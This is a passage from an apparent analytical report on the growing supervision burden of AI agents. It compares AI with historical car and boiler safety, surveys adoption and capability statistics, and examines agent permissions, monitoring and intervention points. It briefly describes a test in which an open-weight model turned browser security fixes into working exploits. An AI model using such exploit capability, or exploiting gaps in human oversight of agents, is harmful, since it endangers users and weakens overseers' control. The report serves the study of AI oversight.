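| 1909 | 2.6 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1923 | 85.0 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1941 | 333.6 | 38,142 | 11.43 |
| 1943 | 208.2 | 22,727 | 10.92 |
| 1972 | 1,259.8 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1974 | 1,280.5 | 46,049 | 3.60 |
| 2011 | 2,946.1 | 32,479 | 1.10 |
| 2024 | 3,294.0 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The death rate per mile peaked in 1909, while annual deaths peaked in 1972. Over those 63 years, driving became much safer per mile, but annual deaths rose 47-fold. The earliest rates are rough, since the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 1923 as the first year with an estimate of miles driven. But the council's count shows a similar long decline, with the rate falling 93% between 1923 and 2023.

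Long-run averages suggest that road deaths began to fall after 1972 more because growth in driving slowed than because safety improved faster. From 1923 to 1972, the death rate fell by 3.1% a year while driving grew by 5.7% a year, so deaths tripled. From 1972 to 2011, the rate fell only slightly faster, by 3.5% a year, but driving grew by just 2.2% a year, and deaths fell by 42%. Had driving kept growing at its earlier pace, deaths would have kept rising by about 2% a year, even with the faster improvement in safety.

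Although the death rate fell over the long run, it rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, and annual deaths rose by 40%. Congress authorised federal safety standards for new cars in 1966, and the rate began to fall again. The sharpest drop came in 1974, during an oil shortage and just after the introduction of a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Americans drove only 2.5% less than in 1973, but deaths fell by 16%, so most of that year's improvement came from safer driving or safer conditions. We can't tell from these totals how much the speed limit contributed. Annual deaths climbed back above 51,000 in 1979 before falling again.

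Two sudden drops in driving show that the death rate depends on more than the car. Between 1941 and 1943, wartime driving fell by 38% and deaths fell by 40%. In 2020, driving fell by 11% from the previous year, but deaths rose by 7% because the death rate rose from 1.11 to 1.34. The cars on the road were nearly the same as in 2019, but who drove them, and how, had presumably changed.

While road deaths fell between 1972 and 2024, the number of licensed drivers doubled from 118 million to 240 million, and registered vehicles rose from 119 million to 298 million. These counts don't measure hours of official work, and computers have surely made each record easier to keep. Still, a country can reduce the harm while the number of things it has to track keeps growing.

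### How boiler inspection grew up

During the 1850s, a boiler exploded in the United States almost once every four days, according to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* by Munich Re, which now owns that insurer. Most people called the explosions acts of God, and factory owners expected to lose a worker or two.

Congress had to act sooner on steamboats. A law of 1838 required periodic inspections but proved weak. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* records seven explosions that killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a stronger law. The new law set standards for boilers, safety valves and operating pressures, and required operators of passenger steamboats to hold licences. The Treasury hired the inspectors.

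*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of explosions, deaths and steamboat traffic, finds that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, unlike the weaker 1838 law. But the 1852 law gets too much of the credit, because boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning. The study suggests that the government's research into boilers, and its efforts to spread the results, may have mattered more than its rules. As with cars, a run of terrible accidents occurred even as the accident rate fell.

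On land, a private company did much of the early checking. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. Because it paid for explosions, it had a reason to prevent them that many factory owners apparently lacked. Its standards soon became the usual specifications for building and maintaining boilers, according to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that the company's inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers one February. They carried out 261 external examinations and used the more demanding checks less often, with 84 internal examinations and 18 pressure tests.

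Inspection didn't end boiler explosions quickly. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in March 1881 that the company had counted 170 in the United States in 1880, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives 159 for the same year. Both figures are well above the roughly 90 a year implied for the 1850s, but without a count of the boilers in use, these totals can't show whether the average boiler had become safer.

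ASME conceived its boiler code in 1911, and it names an explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory as one of the failures that proved the need for boiler laws. According to Invention & Technology's *Safety*, the code, published in 1914–15, was the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers. State inspectors then formed the National Board to enforce the code uniformly. An early statement of the Board's aims was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp", according to a history by the Board.

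A common code lowers t, the time each review takes in the burden formula. An inspector can compare a boiler with a published standard instead of working out whether the design is sound, and a state can accept another state's stamp instead of repeating the work. But someone still has to look at each boiler, so the work grows with N. The National Board later argued that inspections prevent accidents, on the grounds that inspectors find far more violations than there are accidents. This is weak evidence, since most violations might never have caused an accident. The steamboat study is more convincing because it compares safety before and after a law.

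### Where AI differs from cars and boilers

Until driverless cars appeared, every additional car trip came with a driver to watch the road. Oversight capacity therefore grew automatically with use, although some drivers did the job badly. It doesn't grow this way with AI agents, because one person can start hundreds of them and can't watch them all. A given increase in AI use may therefore create a larger shortage of supervision than the same increase in driving did.

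Cars and boilers also mostly fail one at a time. Even vehicles that share a defect rarely all crash on the same day. Copies of an AI model can all fail together, as in the example of the office's 400 agents. A developer that finds a fault once has found it for every user, so central testing can replace a lot of local checking. But shared failures make the private inspection that worked for boilers harder to finance. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will almost always pay between $7 million and $13 million. If all the customers depend on one model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It would need far larger reserves for the same average loss.

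Repairs spread at different speeds too. If a new brake prevented half of all fatal crashes but came only in new cars, its benefits would spread as owners replaced their cars. If they replaced 6% of the fleet each year, starting with the oldest cars, 30% of cars would have the brake after five years and deaths would be about 15% lower. A developer can update an AI model that it hosts for every user at once, although it can't recall already downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A manufacturer doesn't redesign a boiler after it is installed, but an AI update may change behaviour that somebody has already checked. If a company has 1,000 deployments, retests each one for three hours after every update, and receives six updates a year, retesting takes 18,000 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs.

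Finally, software spreads without new factories for its users. AI needs data centres, but an office can start using it over its existing internet connection. So the number of deployments, N, can grow before supervision develops. In the United States, 77 years passed between the first federal boiler law and the comprehensive code, while the average country adopted the internet within six years of its invention. Reorganising work may still take decades, as it did with electric motors, and that would slow the growth in what each deployment does. It would slow it less where an office can turn a chatbot into an agent by adding a scaffold, without rebuilding its premises.

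## Is AI use growing faster than AI capability?

Nobody counts all the AI deployments in an economy, or the actions they take. The closest substitutes are surveys of firms and workers, user counts from the companies that sell AI, and estimates of how much work the world's AI chips could do. These measures grow at very different rates, and most measures of capability have risen faster than the number of users.

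### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys a panel of 1.2 million businesses, each of which answers every 12 weeks. Since September 2023 it has asked whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. At first the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that wrote its newsletter with a chatbot could answer no. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that the share of firms using AI by this narrow measure grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, from just under 6% to just under 10%.

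In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and by the end of the year about 18% of firms said yes. Much of the increase came from the new wording. The reported rate in manufacturing was 159% higher under the new question than under the old one, and actual use surely didn't more than double in a few weeks. The old and new figures therefore can't be treated as a single series.

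Under the new wording, use rose slowly at first. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* puts it between 17% and 20% of firms from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Bureau's figures for the following months by firm size. Over the six surveys up to 4 October, average use ranged from 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees to 40.7% of firms with at least 250. Weighting each size by its share of all firms gives an overall average of about 23%, which is near the bottom of that range because about 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. Since this average covers about three months, the rate in early October was probably about a percentage point higher.

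The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, to comply with an executive order. The Bureau now asks whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this was formerly known as artificial intelligence. A firm that uses AI to forecast its sales might hesitate to call that superintelligence. The new name could explain a drop or jump in the share in later surveys.

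### Firms, workers and payments

Even when the question stays the same, the share depends on whether one counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI in a business function from November 2025 to January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The difference is large because firms with at least 250 employees use AI more than small firms do and provide 56% of American jobs, though they make up only 0.9% of firms.

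The same paper reports that in 23% of firms, workers used AI for their own tasks. This is higher than 18% because some employees use AI at firms that haven't adopted it. Among the firms that had adopted it, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. The survey listed 15 functions, so most of these firms could use AI in many more. A firm that goes from two functions to eight has four times as many to supervise, but it gives the same answer to the Bureau's main question.

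Surveys of executives give much higher shares. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms were using AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the American part of this work, and its November 2025 survey implies that 78% of the labour force works at a firm that uses AI. The Atlanta survey includes far more large firms than the Census survey, and Allen thinks this and the weighting by employment explain much of the gap. He also suspects that executives feel some pressure to say they use AI.

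Ramp, a company that manages spending for businesses, tracks payments instead. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 55.9% of the American businesses in Ramp's index paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses, but they are Ramp's customers, not a random sample. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the index misses free tools, AI built into other software and how heavily businesses use what they buy. The index can also count a firm that bought a subscription but doesn't use it.

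It makes sense to use more than one of these shares when estimating oversight work. Some tasks, such as setting permissions, arise once per firm, so the total depends on how many firms use AI. The amount of AI output to review depends more on how many workers use AI and what they ask it to do.

### How many people use AI

The share of workers who use AI has recently stopped growing in one of the best surveys, the Real-Time Population Survey, which polls Americans aged 18 to 64 online. Allen reports that 40.7% of workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their jobs in November 2025, up by almost a third in a year. In August 2026 the figure was 40.5%, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use it in many occupations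 and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do.

The number of AI users worldwide is still rising, although ChatGPT's growth has slowed. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that ChatGPT's weekly users doubled in seven months, from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about 1.5 times as many as 13 months earlier. Alphabet announced in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, also about 1.5 times the 650 million it had a year earlier. We can't add the two totals because many people use both apps, and OpenAI counts weekly users while Alphabet counts monthly users.

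Much of the recent growth in AI use has come from outside the United States. The number of daily ChatGPT users in India grew sevenfold in a year, while the share of American voters using AI at least once or twice a week barely changed during the second half of 2025. A survey of American workers could therefore miss much of the growth in the number of people using AI.

### How much they use it

Many of the people in these counts use AI very little. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives used it in a typical week, but for only 1.5 hours on average. In the August 2026 survey, Americans spent 5.3% of their total working hours using generative AI. If everyone worked a 40-hour week, that would be about two hours a week per worker, or five hours for each worker who uses it.

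Regular use seems to be growing faster than use of any kind. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, based on polls by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. In the March poll, half of Americans had used an AI service in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), so there were many occasional users who could become regular ones.

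But the level of daily use depends heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24% of adults said they used chatbots daily in February 2026, a month before Epoch AI's figure of 8%. Somebody who skips weekends might well say they use chatbots daily, yet fall short of six days a week. Comparing two polls that ask the same question avoids this problem, but Epoch AI can't extend its comparison because its highest answer since October has been "5 or more days" (*Polling on AI usage*, 2026).

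Hours and days of human use also miss much of what agents do, since someone may spend ten minutes giving an agent instructions and then leave it to work all night. One can estimate this activity from the chips that run the models. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines data on chip sales with an index of how fast each chip runs agents. (Inference means running a trained model.) Capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The difference arises because newer chips run agents better than their raw speed suggests.

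Capacity only sets an upper limit on use, and developers need some of the same chips for training. But little capacity is probably idle, since Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. If activity grew as fast as capacity, 4.6-fold, while the number of users grew 1.5-fold, activity per user would have roughly tripled. On this rough estimate, recent growth in AI activity came more from increased activity per user than from new users.

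AI use is growing fastest inside the laboratories. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents by what that use would cost an outside customer. If it kept doubling every month, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so this pace can't last long.

### How fast capability is growing

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by timing skilled people on the same tasks, which are mostly in software. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles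 every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without assuming that METR knew exactly how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the measured human times were all too long or too short by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The data are weakest for long tasks. As of an early 2026 update, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

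Real work may also be harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work on their own research. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If Naam is right, the tenfold figure describes progress on tidy tasks but overstates it on the messier jobs that companies would like to hand over.

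The *Remote Labor Index* is closer to ordinary paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects at least as well as the human professional did. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored about 21%, so roughly half of the gain came with a single release.

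### The growth rates together

The rates below are listed from slowest to fastest yearly pace, with the fall in prices last. Several cover periods shorter or longer than a year.

| Measure | Change | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers using generative AI for work | 40.7% to 40.5%, November 2025 to August 2026 | None | Allen; Harvard University |
| US firms using AI in any function | 18% to about 23%, around December 2025 to summer 2026 | About 1.5-fold a year | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*; calculation from Willison |
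| Weekly users of ChatGPT (2026 total from OpenAI) | Nearly 800 million to 1.2 billion, August 2025 to September 2026 | About 1.5-fold a year | Epoch AI; OpenAI |
| Monthly users of the Gemini app | 650 million to 1 billion, year to October 2026 | About 1.5-fold a year | Alphabet |
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | Just under 6% to just under 10%, year to September 2025 | 1.7-fold a year | Allen |
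| Inference capacity for agents | One year | 4.6-fold a year | Li |
| US adults using AI at least six days a week | 8% to 19%, March to August 2026 | 2.4-fold in five months, a pace of about 8-fold a year | Edelman |
| Time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | About 10-fold a year | Kinniment and colleagues |
| Remote Labor Index, best score | 2.5% to 41.3%, October 2025 to November 2026 | 16.5-fold in about a year | Mazeika and colleagues; Anthropic |
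| Coding-agent use by OpenAI researchers | Recent months only | About 2-fold a month | Emberson |
| Price of a given AI performance | Falls 47% a quarter | About 13-fold fall a year | Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* |

The table's growth rates for capability and for the share of firms using AI aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that capability is growing about seven times as fast as the share. The share can't exceed 100%, so if 23% of firms use AI, it can grow at most about 4.3-fold, whereas a time horizon has no upper limit. The share also counts a firm where one person asks a chatbot a question each week the same as a firm with 400 agents.

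The same progress can also look large or small depending on whether one counts successes or failures. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose 16.5-fold, but the share of projects that fell short of the professional's work dropped by only about 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. A company deciding whether to try an agent might care about the first change, while somebody checking the agent's work would care more about the second.

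Capability also has no natural unit. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and that the previous record was 169. This does not amount to a 3% improvement, because a score of zero does not mean that a model has no ability. Time horizons at least have a meaningful zero, but equal multiples of time are not equal gains in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

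Longer tasks don't necessarily mean more activity either. Suppose an agent does 100 hours' worth of human work in a week, as 100 one-hour tasks or as ten tasks of ten hours each. The ten-hour tasks require a time horizon about ten times as long, but the amount of work is the same and a reviewer receives fewer, larger pieces. The effect on the reviewer's workload depends on how long each piece takes to check and how often it is wrong, and METR's measure doesn't cover either.

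Finally, the tests measure the best models, which may not be the ones people use or may be far better than they need. In a poll that Epoch AI reported in December 2025, 58% of AI users had looked up information with AI in the past week and only 18% had used it for technical tasks. A model that can work on software for 27 hours might not answer a question about train times any better than last year's model.

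The order of the growth rates is more informative than the ratios between them. The number of firms and people using AI grew more slowly than either activity or capability. This would be true even at the time horizon's older growth rate, which METR put at a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. That pace gives 3.3-fold growth a year, which is well above the 1.5-fold growth in firms and people using AI but below the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity. Whether capability has outpaced the volume of activity therefore depends on whether one trusts the older or the newer time-horizon trend. Naam's evidence from real research work is another reason for doubt.

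These data capture only part of the breadth of AI use, though. While they measure the number of users well, they are a poor measure of the variety of tasks, because a firm that already uses AI can add many new uses without raising the count of firms.

### How capability creates breadth

Improvements in AI are a large part of why people use it more, so the two trends are not separate. The simplest reason is that a better model makes more jobs worth delegating. When the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of freelance projects, a client would have had to discard 39 results out of 40. At a 41.3% success rate, about two in five results are usable, and trying an agent first may save money. If the client does so, the improvement in capability has increased the breadth of use.

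*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two further effects of the falling cost of training. Better chips and methods make it cheaper to train a model to a given standard. More organisations can then afford a model of that standard (the *access effect*), and an organisation that spends as much as before gets a better model (the *performance effect*).

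Suppose a model of a certain quality costs $100 million to train and ten companies have that much to spend. If the cost falls to $10 million, perhaps a hundred companies can train one. The original ten can still spend $100 million each, which now buys a better model, so they stay ahead even as the older model's abilities spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large developers will usually encounter dangerous abilities first, and that governments should use the time before those abilities become widely available to prepare.

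The same two effects apply to running a model. Stewart reports that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years. At that rate, a job that costs $1 today would cost 53 cents in three months and about 8 cents in a year. Epoch AI found that this price fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

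A price drop like this can create many uses at once. An archive with a million old letters might be willing to pay up to 20 cents to have an agent index each one. At $1 a letter, it would index none of them. If the price fell to 8 cents a year later, it could index them all. It would go from no AI actions to at least a million, using a model no better than one it could have bought the year before. On a larger scale, the chips shipped through 2027 could run tens of millions of agents using leading models, or almost 2 billion using cheaper ones.

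Open-weight models widen access further. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that lag is less than one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both figures exclude unreleased models.

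Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches all their users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the weakness it repairs. Bogaart and colleagues describe an isolated test in which Epoch AI's researchers gave this task to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. For about $1,000 each, the model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser by building web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome. Such attacks used to require either scarce expertise or special access to a leading model. Within months, the capability had become more widely available, though we can't tell from an experiment how many people will use it.

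Better models don't automatically bring in new users. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would have grown more than fivefold between November 2025 and August 2026, but the share of Americans using generative AI for work did not change. Near-daily use more than doubled during part of that period. Better models may have first given existing users more reasons to come back, and the remaining workers may have had obstacles other than model quality, such as an employer's rules or a job with little computer work.

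It is hard to attribute growth in the oversight burden to a single cause. Suppose a company's agents take 5,000 actions a day. Switching to a better model would alone raise the total to 12,000, because staff would give it harder jobs. Opening the system to three more departments would alone raise it to 10,000. If the company makes both changes in the same year, the total rises to 30,000, because most of the new departments' work was too difficult for the old model.

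Counting the model first attributes 7,000 of the added actions to the model and 18,000 to the departments. Counting the departments first attributes 5,000 to the departments and 20,000 to the model. Both calculations are correct, and they differ so much because many actions needed both changes. The company also can't read the figures of 12,000 and 10,000 from its logs, because it never made one change without the other. To estimate them, it would have had to keep some departments on the old model for comparison, which few companies have much reason to do.

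## How do agents add supervision work when the model stays the same?

When the imaginary office replaced its chatbot with 400 agents, it kept the same model and changed only the scaffold around it, so any extra supervision there comes from how people set up the agents and how much work they assign them.

### How one request becomes many actions

A language model can only produce text, but that text can include a request to use a tool, such as a command to open a file. If the agent has permission, the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another tool.

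Suppose an employee asks an agent to move Thursday's meeting with a supplier to next week. The agent opens the calendar entry, reads the calendars of four colleagues, searches the inbox for dates the supplier can't make, and looks for a free room. Those seven actions only read information. The agent then moves the calendar entry, books the room and emails the supplier. One sentence from the employee has led to ten actions, three of which change something.

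A person could check this task at 12 points: when setting the agent's permissions, before each of the ten actions, and when reading the agent's summary at the end. Approving only the three changes, instead of all ten actions, would reduce this to five points. The email matters most, because the employee can move the meeting back but can't unsend the email. With a chatbot that had no tools, the employee would only have had to read one draft email.

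The same request can also start several agents. If the main agent gives each of the four colleagues' calendars to a *subagent*, a separate run of the model with its own instructions, it gets back only summaries. If one summary leaves out a doctor's appointment, the main agent has no way of noticing.

A schedule can start the loop with no person present. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from software teams, describes an agent that ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output. A single instruction led to 144 runs a day. Such activity is expensive even when nobody reviews it. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, Anthropic could not afford to serve agents that made thousands of calls a day, so it stopped subscribers on two of its flat-rate plans from using OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold with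 3.2 million users.

### How much freedom people give their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two data sources. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on Claude. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't tell which calls belonged to the same task. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, though nearly all the work is programming.

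In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn takes about 45 seconds, and that barely changed during the study. But the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

People also supervised differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to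 change the setting. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and experienced users, who allow agents more independence, may also bring more complex tasks.

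Claude itself did the classifying, and Anthropic found that it sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was, so the true shares are probably lower. But a customer may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, covers only one company's models, and includes some security tests that look like real dangerous activity.

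Because so few actions are irreversible, companies could reduce supervision work by reviewing only those. At a rate of 0.8%, the company with 200,000 actions a day would have about 1,600 irreversible ones. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 53 hours a day, compared with 333 hours for reviewing 5% of all actions. But nearly half the calls in the sample were for software engineering, where it is often easy to restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that answers customers or makes payments would take a much higher share of irreversible actions. This approach would also miss reversible mistakes, which can do harm before anyone reverses them.

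### Is there slack between what models can do and what people let them do?

Claude's longest turns grew smoothly rather than jumping with each model release, which suggests that people didn't let it work for longer only because it had become more capable. Anthropic attributes the growth partly to regular users trusting the tool more, giving it more ambitious tasks and benefiting from improvements to the product around the model. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

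Anthropic infers from this evidence that there is a *deployment overhang*, a gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy users give them. If the gap is large, agents could do much more, and need much more supervision, even if nobody trained a better model.

The overhang is hard to measure, though. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while only one in 1,000 turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly, because time horizons measure how long tasks take humans and turn lengths measure how long the model works.

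Later evidence also weakens the argument from the smooth rise. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space notes that the longest turns then recovered when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In Jellyfish Research's data from the spring, the longest turns with that model stayed between 70 and 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes during early use before settling near 90. Jellyfish suggests that users need time to learn what a new model can do. If so, a gradual rise could still come from better models.

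Comparing people who use the same product gives stronger evidence that capability isn't the only cause. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for running agents. In one week in June 2026, about two thirds of outside users never had two agents working at once, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's staff. Among staff, 28.6% had five or more agents running at once at some point. Johnston and colleagues argue that use would look similar everywhere if it depended only on the model. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, and they learn from colleagues who know the tools well. They may also get new models early, so the comparison doesn't fully remove the effect of capability.

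### Where the checking moves

When people stop approving each step an agent takes, they have to check it in other ways. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call this the "reduced-supervision paradox" in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. An agent is more useful when nobody has to watch it, but people then depend more on its permissions, its records and their ability to stop it or repair the damage. Someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do, keep enough evidence to notice when it goes wrong, and check the result.

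Setting agents' permissions in advance can take much less time than approving each action. If an office had 400 agents that each took 200 actions a day, and each approval took a minute, approvals would take 1,333 hours a day. Setting permissions would take 800 hours once, at two hours per agent. The office would then need to revise the permissions when the work changed and repair any mistakes they allowed.

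Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages: permission, the action itself, a record of it, a point where someone can stop it, an independent check of the result, recovery, and a way for the people affected to challenge it. Suppose the office's agent emails the supplier the wrong date. The log may record every step, but the supplier can't see it and may not know an agent wrote the email. A confirmation box that appears after the email has gone out is too late to stop it. Shi and DiFranzo would put human attention just before actions that are hard to reverse or that affect outsiders, and wherever the agent is very uncertain.

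Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers. Forty clearly showed the agent's use of tools, and 37 clearly showed its monitoring records. Only six made clear where a person could intervene, four described an independent check, two covered recovery and one explained how to challenge an action. These counts don't measure how common the controls are, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail and companies may have controls they don't publish. But a deployer reading such documents would usually learn much more about what an agent can do than about how to stop it or undo its work.

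### How many agents there could be

The monthly doubling in coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on coding agents. The investor Tunguz puts the figure for late March at $14. Willison describes a plateau of around $150 to $165 into July, followed by a steep climb, and guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A better model may therefore explain much of the increase.

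By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who did nothing but watch that work could spend only about 19 minutes on each hour of it. Agents that run for longer may not need constant attention, but OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

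Outside the laboratories, the supply of chips limits how many agents can run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains Epoch AI's estimate for hardware made through 2027. Epoch AI used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component in short supply, to calculate how many leading AI chips could be made. It then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once, counting each continuous session as one agent. Such a session runs for 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee works. The roughly 1.9 billion agents that the chips could run on a cheaper model would therefore work as many hours as 8 billion employees. With the most capable models, the equivalent is 140 million to 700 million employees.

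This is an estimate of what the hardware could do. It assumes that companies build enough data centres in time, and it doesn't address whether anyone would pay for so many agents. According to Li and Bye, if a fifth of the computing power were sold at today's prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' annual revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. So either prices will fall a lot or far fewer agents will run than the hardware could support. Such estimates are also very uncertain. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that a company like OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

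Each agent can also do more when people connect it to more software. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for such connections. In Codex, a plugin can bundle these connections with *skills*, which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of work. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly Codex users who used a skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Plugins accounted for much of this growth, but the figures don't count connections, because some skills contain only instructions. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has released plugins for 62 business applications.

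Someone should decide what an agent may do in each application it can reach. If the office connects each of its 400 agents to five applications, it has 2,000 sets of permissions to manage, and with ten applications it has 4,000. Giving agents with the same job the same permissions would reduce the work, but a mistake in those permissions would then affect every agent with that job.

### When counting pairs exaggerates the problem

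The number of interactions between agents can grow faster than the number of agents. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 10 agents to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, a factor of 110. If every pair could cause a problem that neither agent would cause alone, supervision would soon become impossible.

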